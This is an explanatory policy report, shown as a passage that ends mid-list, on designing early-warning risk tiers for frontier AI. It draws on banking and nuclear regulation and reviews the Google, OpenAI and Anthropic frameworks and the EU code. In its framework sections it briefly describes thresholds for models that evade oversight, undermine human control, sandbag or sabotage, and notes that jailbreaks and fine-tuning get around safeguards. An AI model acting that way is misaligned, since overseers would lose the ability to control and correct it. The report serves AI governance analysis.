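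Of the 299 banks that survived the period or closed without failing, 223 were still in trouble at the end of it. Another 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were open and off the regulators' lists of weak banks. The triggers therefore produced few obvious false alarms, but this was a sign that they fired late, when most of the banks were already hard to rescue. Nearly half of the 270 banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

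The GAO explained that capital lags behind other signs of a bank's health. A bank first makes risky loans, perhaps too many of them to property developers. Then borrowers miss payments and earnings fall. Capital drops only once the bank has recorded the losses, and by then regulators may be unable to save the bank.

Better measures were available. The GAO found that bad loans, shortages of ready cash and heavy concentration in one kind of lending all helped to predict failure one or two years ahead. These measures were also better at identifying the banks that failed without triggering the capital tiers. Regulators also covered many of them in their examinations. In mid-2008, regulators had 117 banks on their problem list but only 33 in the three lowest capital tiers.

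Regulators often did little with these warnings. More than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year. In many cases they took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank failed or entered the capital process. The 1991 law's compulsory tiers were based on capital, a lagging measure. The law also told regulators to set standards for loan quality, earnings and management, which are leading measures, but it let them decide whether to act when a bank fell short, and the GAO had previously found that they made little use of this power.

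Regulators replied that the law was never meant for such a steep decline, but had still helped them close banks in an orderly way and encouraged banks to raise capital. Their inspectors general also mostly blamed the law's design. Their joint review, Federal Reserve OIG (2011), concluded that regulators had applied the law appropriately, but that the sudden downturn and the law's reliance on capital had limited its effect.

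The GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would force them to act early, and the regulators generally agreed. Of the 29 experts the GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to change the system. Some favoured higher capital ratios, which would prompt action sooner but still rely on capital, a measure that shows trouble late. Others favoured a new trigger, such as the quality of a bank's loans, though the GAO warned that this might be hard to implement. An earlier trigger would probably also have caught more banks that would have recovered on their own.

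### Which of these features AI lacks

AI is best placed to measure risk early, since a capability score can change long before anyone is hurt. Counting deaths or financial losses would be closer to the event scale and would probably come too late for the worst harms. But an early measure also has to predict the harm, and nobody has yet shown how well capability scores do that.

The lack of data matters most here. The GAO could test its banking indicators against 295 failures. Nuclear regulators have few meltdowns to count but many lesser events. In fiscal year 2013, the NRC screened 458 events and conditions and identified 17 as accident precursors, meaning events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*).

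Nuclear engineers can also model an accident that has never happened. They use probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the colours, which Wisakanto and colleagues adapt for AI. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) describe it as fundamentally based on modelling systems. Engineers estimate how often pumps, valves and operators fail, then work out which combinations would damage the core. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, so AI developers cannot yet do the same calculation reliably. The nuclear industry also took a long time to collect such data. US regulators published their first full study of this kind in 1975, 25 years before the colours came into use.

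AI also has few fixed responses to warnings. Behrens and Özcan found that AI risk management relied mainly on companies governing themselves, and that both the warning conditions and the actions that might follow were loosely defined. The EU's AI Act has since added some binding duties. This gap is easier to close than the shortage of data, because a government can decide what a warning will require before it knows exactly how accurate the warning is. The banks' watch lists are a good reason to do so. Until the data improve, though, the response to a first warning should probably be closer to a White inspection than to a shutdown.

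AI regulators would also have to be much faster than the NRC, which aims to settle the final colour of a serious finding within 255 days. That is tolerable at a nuclear plant because the operator has usually fixed the fault long before then, and the colour mainly determines how much extra inspection follows. In the hypothetical example of a model that could attack power grids, a review that began in January and took 255 days would have confirmed the level 2 result in September, when the model might have reached level 5.

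## Fixing the intolerable level and dividing the harm scale below it

The NRC could place its colour bands because it already had a limit on the chance of core damage. AI has no agreed limit, so anyone setting early-warning tiers for it has to first decide how much harm, at what likelihood, is intolerable.

### Who should set the intolerable level

At the moment AI companies decide how much risk is tolerable, often without stating a figure, because any company that releases a model accepts some chance that a criminal or terrorist will misuse it. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy to make this decision, and better incentives. Most of the harm from an AI-assisted attack would fall on people outside the company. If regulators don't act, though, Koessler and colleagues would rather have companies set limits than have no limits.

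Caputo and colleagues also think the question belongs to governments and public debate. Raman and colleagues would divide the work by type of harm. For harms that build up slowly across society, researchers and civil society groups would estimate the severity, regulators would set the acceptable level, and developers would keep their models below it. For single catastrophes, the developers of frontier models would be responsible for the estimates.

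Letting a developer estimate its own risk is risky, since it gains from a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the developer's estimates, make their own, or require the developer to split the work among several assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it. An assessor who sees only one step will find it harder to influence the overall estimate.

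Experts mostly reject letting any one party set the thresholds. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 people from government, business, academia and civil society rated 98 statements in autumn 2024, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest average of all, −1.43. Governments alone scored −0.42, and governments and companies together −0.03. Respondents preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

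A panel seems a good place to debate the figure, but it can't enforce one. The same experts wanted thresholds that government authorities could enforce (1.46), so a government would have to adopt the panel's figure.

### What the limit has to cover

A limit such as "no more than a one-in-10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths" is incomplete. Koessler and colleagues describe what else a regulator has to specify, and several of these choices can make the same figure strict or lax.

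If the regulator measures every danger in the same unit, such as deaths or dollars, a company can compare a cyber risk with a biological one and spend its safety budget accordingly. Without a common unit, the company may accidentally hold one danger to a much stricter standard than another. Koessler and colleagues would let regulators start with harms that are fairly easy to measure, such as deaths, but warn against neglecting discrimination or disinformation because they are harder to measure.

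If a limit applies to each scenario separately, the total risk it allows also depends on the number of scenarios. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. An AI regulator who overlooked this could allow much more risk than intended. A limit of one in 10,000 for all AI-assisted attacks combined is fairly strict, but the same limit for each of 20 kinds of attack allows a total risk of about one in 500.

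A risk limit also needs to specify a period and an area. Aviation regulators set risk limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. A one-year period might suit an AI company's planning, but a terrorist group could take several years to develop a biological weapon, which that period would miss. US nuclear regulators consider individuals within 1 mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. AI companies provide their services globally, so their limit may have to cover the whole world.

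If the limit applies to an increase in risk, the regulator should state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Someone also has to decide which harms to attribute to a model. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts harm to users and harm by malicious users, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Raman and colleagues, by contrast, include socioeconomic disruption and discrimination among their intolerable risks. The narrower rule is easier to enforce, because nobody can readily trace a rise in unemployment to one company's model. But it would set no limit on slow damage such as job losses, so a regulator who adopted it would need a separate scale for the harms it leaves out.

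### Choosing the figure

Regulators in other industries have set their figures in three main ways, according to Koessler and colleagues. Some looked at risks that people already accept, such as those of driving. Most seem to have copied another industry or country. A few compared costs and benefits systematically.

Copying existing limits gives a fairly consistent answer for the risk to one person, since many regulators use a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, but not for disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a review of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. In Britain, a yearly chance of one in a million is acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. In Switzerland, a yearly chance of one in a billion is unacceptable for tunnels and fixed installations. The British limit allows a risk 1,000 times greater than one the Swiss limit rules out. The different activities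 may explain some of the gap, but a regulator who copied either limit would be making a very large choice without examining it.

Some regulators are deliberately stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is a yearly chance of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, one in 10 million for 100 deaths, and one in a billion for 1,000. Each time the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted chance falls a hundredfold. For a million deaths, the same rule would allow a yearly chance of one in a quadrillion. No AI developer could show that its model meets that limit, so the formula can't be used for AI, although the principle of extra caution about large disasters may still apply.

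Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a proper comparison of costs and benefits, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. Maritime regulators set a rough precedent when they calculated aviation's benefit for each death it causes, using airline revenue as the measure, and applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since a company may earn little from a scientific discovery its model makes possible.

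The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey gave mild and nearly equal support to three methods: expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about using the risks people accept in daily life (−0.02).

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should consider benefits when they define the intolerable level. The usual advice to ignore benefits above that level applies only when someone uses it to judge a system, because otherwise every profitable launch would reopen the debate over the limit. Regulators can therefore weigh benefits and still set a level that a system must never reach, whatever the benefit.

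Once there is a limit, it can help to place capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Define the acceptable risk.
2. Map the routes by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, starting with a few key scenarios.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without settling them automatically, because the estimates are so unreliable. The surveyed experts were exactly neutral (0.00) on whether crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release. This is awkward for an intolerable level, which is supposed to be absolute. One option Koessler and colleagues mention would keep most of the limit's force by requiring a company whose estimate exceeds it to get the regulator's permission to go ahead. The company would then have to stop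 by default unless it could show that the estimate was wrong.

### Acting at "substantial" risk

Raman and colleagues advise setting thresholds for intolerable risk at about the point where risk becomes "substantial", which leaves a margin of safety before it becomes "severe". On a tiered scale, severe risk would be the intolerable level and substantial risk the trigger below it.

They also call a substantial increase in risk or capability the "critical" level, which serves as an early-warning tier, although they don't use that term. The response at this level can depend on how people use the model. Even a very low risk of privacy breaches may make a model unsuitable for handling health records or voter information, though it could still be suitable for other uses. In fields such as healthcare and lending, they would let regulators forbid a use before risk reaches the critical level if the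 risk estimates are too uncertain.

The margin allows for tests that miss some of a model's abilities and for weak safeguards. Users can get around almost all safeguards with carefully written prompts, known as jailbreaks, or remove them by fine-tuning the model. Raman and colleagues therefore want some thresholds to apply to the model as if it had no safeguards. This is stricter than the Seoul commitments, which let companies take their safeguards into account.

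The margin matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw. Anthropic set its red line at the level of a human expert, and Raman and colleagues suggest that the threshold for open-weight models could be half that. A lower threshold is sensible, though nobody has shown that a model with half an expert's score is half as dangerous. Raman and colleagues also want the margin to allow for cheaper computing and more widespread expertise, both of which can raise the risk from an existing model before anyone reviews the threshold.

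The weakest part of the proposal is that it defines "substantial" as anything greater than detectable, because what testers can detect depends on the size of the test. A trial with 20 volunteers might reveal only a large improvement in their ability to plan an attack, while a trial with 2,000 could reveal a small one. A developer with a poor test would therefore reach the trigger later, even though the margin is supposed to protect against poor tests. Raman and colleagues partly address this by asking for a larger sample when the range of error overlaps the intolerable threshold. Setting the trigger at a stated fraction of the intolerable risk would still be firmer.

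### How many tiers to have

Most of the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted more than one warning tier, but they did not agree on how many.

| Statement about risk thresholds | Average agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| There should be a threshold below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between the two, companies should reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
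| There should be a single threshold, for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| There should be two tiers, for unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk | 0.02 |
| There should be more than two tiers | 0.50 |

The answers are hard to reconcile. The respondents supported an upper threshold, a lower threshold and a rule for the region in between, which amounts to the two-threshold system of British nuclear regulation. Yet they were neutral when asked directly about having two tiers. Some may have taken "two" to mean "only two". About a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed with each of the last two statements, and about 9% said they didn't know. Several commented that the best number of tiers depends on the context.

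Only 114 to 120 people answered each question about the number of thresholds. Schuett and colleagues also did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that this omission may have implied that thresholds are suitable. The results are reasonable evidence that experts dislike single-alarm designs, but they help little in choosing between three tiers and five.

Caputo and colleagues think the number of tiers should depend on how much risk society will tolerate and where the risk comes from. The designer can merge two neighbouring tiers if they would require the same response, and probably should if testers can't tell them apart.

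### Six levels of harm

Wisakanto and colleagues provide one of the most detailed scales of harm for AI. It has six levels of severity:

| Level | Name | Deaths | Damage, as printed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 or more | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 or more | $7 billion | The 9/11 attacks; Hurricane Katrina |
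| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion | The Iraq War; Brexit |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The boundaries come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89, 144 and so on. Level 1 ends at the eighth number, 21, which the scale rounds to 20. To find the end of each later level, one multiplies by the next number in the sequence:

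- Level 2 ends at 21 × 34 = 714, or about 700.
- Level 3 ends at 714 × 55 = 39,270, or about 40,000.
- Level 4 ends at 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030, or about 3.5 million.
- Level 5 ends at 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320, or about 500 million.

The same formula would end level 6 at 117 billion deaths, many times the number of people alive, so in practice that level has no upper limit.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose an accelerating sequence, the Fibonacci numbers, because they expect AI harms to cascade through society, and they picked the starting point to give practical levels. The Fibonacci numbers matter only because they make the steps wider as the levels rise. Level 3 starts at 35 times the death toll of level 2, while level 6 starts at about 143 times that of level 5. On the event scale for nuclear accidents, each step is only about tenfold.

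Like the NRC's wide bands, these steps suit rough estimates but work less well for early warning. An estimate could rise from 40,000 deaths to 3.4 million without leaving level 4, so a scale that relied on severity alone would have its widest gaps at the most severe levels.

Some of the printed damage figures look like mistakes. At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, the figure is $10 million for each death. At that rate, level 4 should start at $400 billion, not $40 billion. The table also lists Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage, in level 3, but it would belong in level 4 if that level started at $40 billion. The $400 trillion at level 6 doesn't fit the rate either, perhaps on purpose, because the rate would give $5,000 trillion, which is more than the world's total wealth.

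The scale also grades job losses. Level 4 starts at 12 million people out of work for a year, but level 5 starts at 15,000. The earlier levels suggest that level 5 should start at about 1 billion. Anyone who uses the table to set real triggers should correct this figure first, because otherwise a company could choose whichever figure suited it.

### Combining severity with likelihood

Wisakanto and colleagues also divide likelihood into bands, most of them covering a factor of ten, and combine severity and likelihood in a matrix that gives each pair of bands a risk level from 0 to 9. The table below leaves out the lowest likelihood band, for events that are practically impossible. That band starts at one in a trillion, so the printed scale has no band for likelihoods between one in a trillion and one in 100 million.

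| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | **7** | **8** | **9** | **9** |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | **7** | **8** | **9** |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | **7** | **8** |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | **8** |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | **7** |
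| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | **7** |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to others to decide which risk levels are acceptable. Suppose a regulator calls risk level 7 intolerable. The 12 cells in bold are then off limits, and they cover these cases:

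- 700 or more deaths, with a chance of at least 1 in 10
- 40,000 or more deaths, with a chance of at least 1 in 100
- 3.5 million or more deaths, with a chance of at least 1 in 1,000
- 500 million or more deaths, with a chance of at least 1 in a million

The regulator can now use risk levels 4, 5 and 6 as early-warning tiers. For example, an AI-assisted attack that would kill 50,000 people has a severity of 4. It enters tier 4 when its likelihood reaches 1 in a million, tier 5 at 1 in 10,000 and tier 6 at 1 in 1,000. It becomes intolerable at 1 in 100.

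To estimate the likelihood, assessors break the attack into steps. They might think there is a 50% chance that the model can help, a 4% chance that someone then misuses it, and a 10% chance that the misuse succeeds. Multiplying these gives 1 in 500, which is tier 6. If someone then publishes a jailbreak and the chance of misuse rises to 40%, the overall likelihood rises to 1 in 50 and the risk becomes intolerable, even though the model has not changed. A regulator who had waited for tier 6 before asking for better safeguards might have had very little time.

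The number of warning tiers depends on the severity of the harm. A harm of severity 3, 4 or 5 can pass through all three tiers before reaching level 7. A harm of severity 6 starts in tier 6 even at a probability of 1 in 100 million, so the worst catastrophes have only one warning tier. That may be reasonable, since almost any real chance of 500 million deaths deserves a strong response, but the duties that would be spread over three tiers for other harms must then all be attached to one.

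The bands also rank some risks oddly. A one-in-five chance of 1,000 deaths has an expected toll of 200 and is risk level 7. A one-in-2,000 chance of 400 million deaths has an expected toll of 200,000 but is only level 6. Using this scale, the regulator would forbid the first risk and allow the second. Dutch nuclear regulators, who are stricter about larger accidents, would find this the wrong way round. Splitting severity 5 in two, or calling level 6 intolerable for that column, would reduce the problem.

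The tier a case falls into also depends on the period of the assessment, which might be one year or five. A 0.3% yearly chance of 50,000 deaths is level 6 over one year, but over five years the chance rises to about 1.5%, which is level 7. The regulator therefore has to fix the period along with the intolerable level, or companies will have a reason to choose the shorter one.

The other choice is how to combine scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level of any scenario, so that low scores elsewhere don't dilute a serious finding. This is better than an average, but it doesn't add the risks together. Ten independent attacks, each with a 0.5% chance of killing 50,000 people, would all be level 6, and so would the overall result. But the chance that at least one of them happens is about 5%, which would be level 7. A regulator could address this by limiting the combined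 risk, as US launch regulators did.

### Where a trigger of 50 deaths falls

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold for a catastrophe at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. On Wisakanto and colleagues' scale, 50 deaths and $1 billion both fall in severity level 2, the second-lowest, which covers 20 to 700 deaths and $200 million to $7 billion in damage.

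If 50 deaths were the intolerable level, the scale would leave little room for warnings, because a tier at level 1 would not start until someone had died or the damage had reached $10 million. The matrix does not help either, because a harm of severity 2 never rises above risk level 5, even if it is certain to happen. A regulator who drew the intolerable line at risk level 7 would therefore never classify as intolerable a harm that a legislator calls catastrophic.

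Neither figure is wrong, but using them together requires adjusting one. A regulator who wanted to keep the 50-death threshold could classify risk level 5 as intolerable and set the warning tiers at levels 3 and 4. A harm of severity 2 would then enter the first tier at a likelihood of 1 in 10,000, the second at 1 in 1,000, and the intolerable region at 1 in 100. This would also make the rest of the matrix much stricter, since a harm causing 3.5 million deaths would become intolerable at a likelihood of 1 in 10 million.

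The scale has a more basic gap at the bottom. It starts at one death or $10 million, so it leaves out near misses. An AI agent that almost shut down a hospital's ventilators, and failed only because a nurse noticed, would have caused no deaths and little damage, so it would not reach level 1. The scale also has no separate measure for injuries. Assessors can still treat a near miss as evidence that a worse event is more likely than they thought, which may move the case up the matrix. But someone has to report the near miss first, and a company required to report only the harms on this scale would have no duty to report it.

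### Harms that resist numbers

Some of the harms that worry people most have no natural unit. Wisakanto and colleagues try to include them by giving each severity level a description as well as a number. For social disruption, level 1 is large protests that do significant economic damage, level 3 is widespread rioting or martial law, and level 6 is the collapse of civilisation. This keeps all the harms on one scale, but it treats martial law as roughly equal to 700 deaths, which people could reasonably dispute.

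For harms that seem inherently qualitative, such as damage to the information environment or to fundamental rights, Caputo and colleagues would base the tiers on a small set of representative scenarios. The top tier would mean that a scenario has fully occurred, and the lower tiers that it has partly occurred.

Suppose the full scenario is a national election that nobody can settle, because AI forgeries have made recordings and official documents worthless as evidence. The tiers might then be:

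| Tier | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | A forged recording leads a public body to announce something false |
| 2 | Courts in several regions stop accepting recordings as evidence |
| 3 | Officials cannot certify the result in one district because of forgeries |
| 4 (intolerable) | Officials cannot certify the national result |

Each tier of this scale is an event that outsiders can check, so a company would find it hard to deny that a tier has been reached. People can use the scale without estimating a probability or putting a monetary value on democracy.

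The tiers depend on the harm unfolding roughly as written. Forgeries might disrupt a national election before any court had changed its rules, and the scale would then jump from tier 1 to tier 4. Caputo and colleagues accept that nobody can map every scenario for a general-purpose system. They want the chosen scenarios to cover failed safeguards, effects on whole institutions, and unexpected interactions between systems, as well as deliberate misuse. Several short scenarios would probably give better protection than one long one.

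Partial realisation is also a lagging measure, like a bank's capital. A technique from Wisakanto and colleagues could help, in which assessors start from a final harm and work backwards to the conditions that make it possible. In the election example, those might include a model that can imitate any voice from a few seconds of audio, and the lack of a reliable way to verify official recordings. Both could exist before anyone had forged anything, so a designer could put them in a tier below the first event. That tier would rest partly on what a model can do, which testers could check before its release.

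## Capability tiers in company frameworks and the EU code

AI companies define most of their published tiers by what a model can do. Much of the format comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 METR proposed that each developer publish a policy answering five questions: which abilities would make its current protections inadequate, which protections it relies on, how it will catch warning signs in time, whether it will pause if the protections fall behind, and how outsiders can hold it to its commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still lists the proposal among its influences.

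A company could answer all five questions with a policy that set only one limit. Companies therefore had to decide whether to add lower tiers, and they have made different choices.

### Google's critical, alert and tracked levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of its AI lab, Google DeepMind, is the most explicit about warnings. Version 3.1, published in April, uses three kinds of threshold:

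- At a **critical capability level**, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google traces the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and works out the least a model would need to be able to do.
- An **alert threshold** lies slightly below a critical level. It should fire if a model might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment.
- At a **tracked capability level**, the heightened risk is of harm that is significant but not severe.

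Version 3.1 introduced the tracked levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a company post updated in April 2026, explains that Google added them to find less extreme risks sooner. So far there are only two, one for weapons and one for models that can evade oversight. Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have critical levels but no tracked ones. The lack of a tracked level for cyberattacks is odd, because small harms seem most likely to come before large ones in cybersecurity.

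When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal and, if needed, external experts assess how close it is to the critical level. Google then draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If the experts find that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold. Moving it is reasonable if the original test was too easy, but this option also lets Google respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it. An early version of the framework tied testing to a sixfold increase in computing power, while the current one gives no figure for the gap between alert and critical levels.

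Google's tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons differ in the harm that could result. Both definitions start with a model that "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", where uplift means extra help compared with a world without generative AI. At the critical level, the result is "additional expected harm at severe scale". At the tracked level, it is a "material risk" of attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm".

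The two levels describe the attackers and the scenarios in the same words but differ in the size of the harm, so the tracked level is not a halfway point in skill. A model that could help a small group release a toxic gas in one building, but could not help it start an epidemic, would reach only the tracked level. If small attacks are also easier to assist, models will reach the tracked level first, and it will work as an early warning. If a model became able to help with both at about the same time, the tracked level would give no lead time, and Google would have to rely on the alert threshold.

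Neither definition includes a number, such as how many deaths would be severe, and Google does not describe the reference scenarios, so an outsider could not use the definitions to grade a model. Even a rough figure would help, because 500 deaths could currently count as either significant or severe.

At both the tracked and critical levels, Google develops and tests safeguards, and an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before the model's general release. The critical level adds a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and a recommended level of security against theft. Google aims to inform governments only at the critical level, and only if the model poses a material risk to public safety that safeguards have not dealt with. It therefore promises outsiders no early information at the tracked level.

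The other tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then assesses the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model inside the company. If it finds that risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

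Above this tracked level are two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the first when people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. The first is a lagging measure because the acceleration has to happen before a model reaches it. The stealth level is a better early warning because doubt about the model's abilities is enough to trigger it.

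### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training to make known weapons | Helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
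| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

At the High threshold, OpenAI must secure the model against theft during development and, for weapons and cyberattacks, add safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, it needs safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model. Version 2 of the framework did not specify those safeguards, so it required OpenAI to halt development at Critical until the company had worked them out.

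OpenAI's High tier serves as a warning for Critical, but it is already a dangerous level, defined as a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI has no lower tier with a duty attached.

OpenAI comes closest to arguing for early-warning tiers in its self-improvement threshold. It calls High an "earlier milestone" by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security needed for Critical. High is thus meant to give OpenAI time to prepare, but the only specific requirement at High is better security.

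OpenAI also gives two alternative triggers for Critical self-improvement, which it labels leading and lagging. The leading trigger is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging trigger is developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. If "several" means three months, OpenAI would develop about three more generations before the lagging trigger fired.

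OpenAI sets no High or Critical thresholds for its five "research categories", which include sandbagging, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI's main duty is to study these dangers and develop better tests for them. A finding can still affect the safeguards a model needs. For example, if a model can work towards a harmful goal for a long time without direction, and is also High or Critical in one of the three main areas, OpenAI requires a report on the safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself.

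A danger gets thresholds only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last condition excludes slow-building harms that people could still reverse, however large they become.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. For cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, having three tiers instead of two does not really add a warning level, because Tier 2 closely follows the wording of the earlier High level and Tier 3 that of Critical. Tier 1 describes models that add little to what people can already find or do, and has no specific duty attached.

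The governance framework also sets a much lower bar for severe harm. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. Yet the capability thresholds in the two documents are nearly the same. If OpenAI had derived the thresholds from an amount of harm, such a large reduction in that amount should have changed at least some of them. This supports the earlier criticism that the company does not link its thresholds to its definition of harm.

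OpenAI applies a margin of safety. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out. It did this in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a model called Astra. It later confirmed these abilities in *Path to Astra* (2026).

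The episode also led OpenAI to consider measures beyond its tiers. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Such a requirement would not depend on a test detecting a particular ability, so it could help when a model jumps several tiers at once.

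### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two of them are successive levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the upper one if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

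Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth covers AI that automates research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself, though for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can be far apart:

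| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep up existing filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New types of weapon | Extend equally strong protections to more uses; advise governments on detection | The same kind of argument, but for well-funded attackers too |
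| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and reports | Protection against top-tier states and the company's own insiders |

Anthropic's plans for addressing weapons risks require protective action. Its plan for addressing sabotage by its models consists mostly of monitoring and reporting, although it also expects to meet the industry standard. That standard becomes more demanding as the danger grows. While sabotage is merely plausible, a developer can argue that its models aren't capable enough. Once the risk is harder to dismiss, the developer will probably need evidence from monitoring and from the models' behaviour. The standard works like a series of tiers, but without fixed points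 at which the burden of proof rises.

The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to turn an idea into a trigger. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the rate of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. Suppose the computing power developers use and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

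In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This makes sense because the company wants to detect runaway acceleration, but the warning would come late, since AI could be doing a large share of the research without meeting either condition. Anthropic notes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties.

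The 2024 version of the policy included a "checkpoint" for models that could act autonomously. Reaching it required more tests and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but not the safeguards themselves. This is almost exactly what an early-warning tier should do, but none of the four current thresholds is equivalent.

The duties that apply above the thresholds have also changed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3 limits the firm commitment to delay to certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained.

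### What the EU code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. The chapter sets no tiers of its own. Each company that signs has to write them, subject to these conditions:

- The tiers must describe model capabilities. They can also include other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk.
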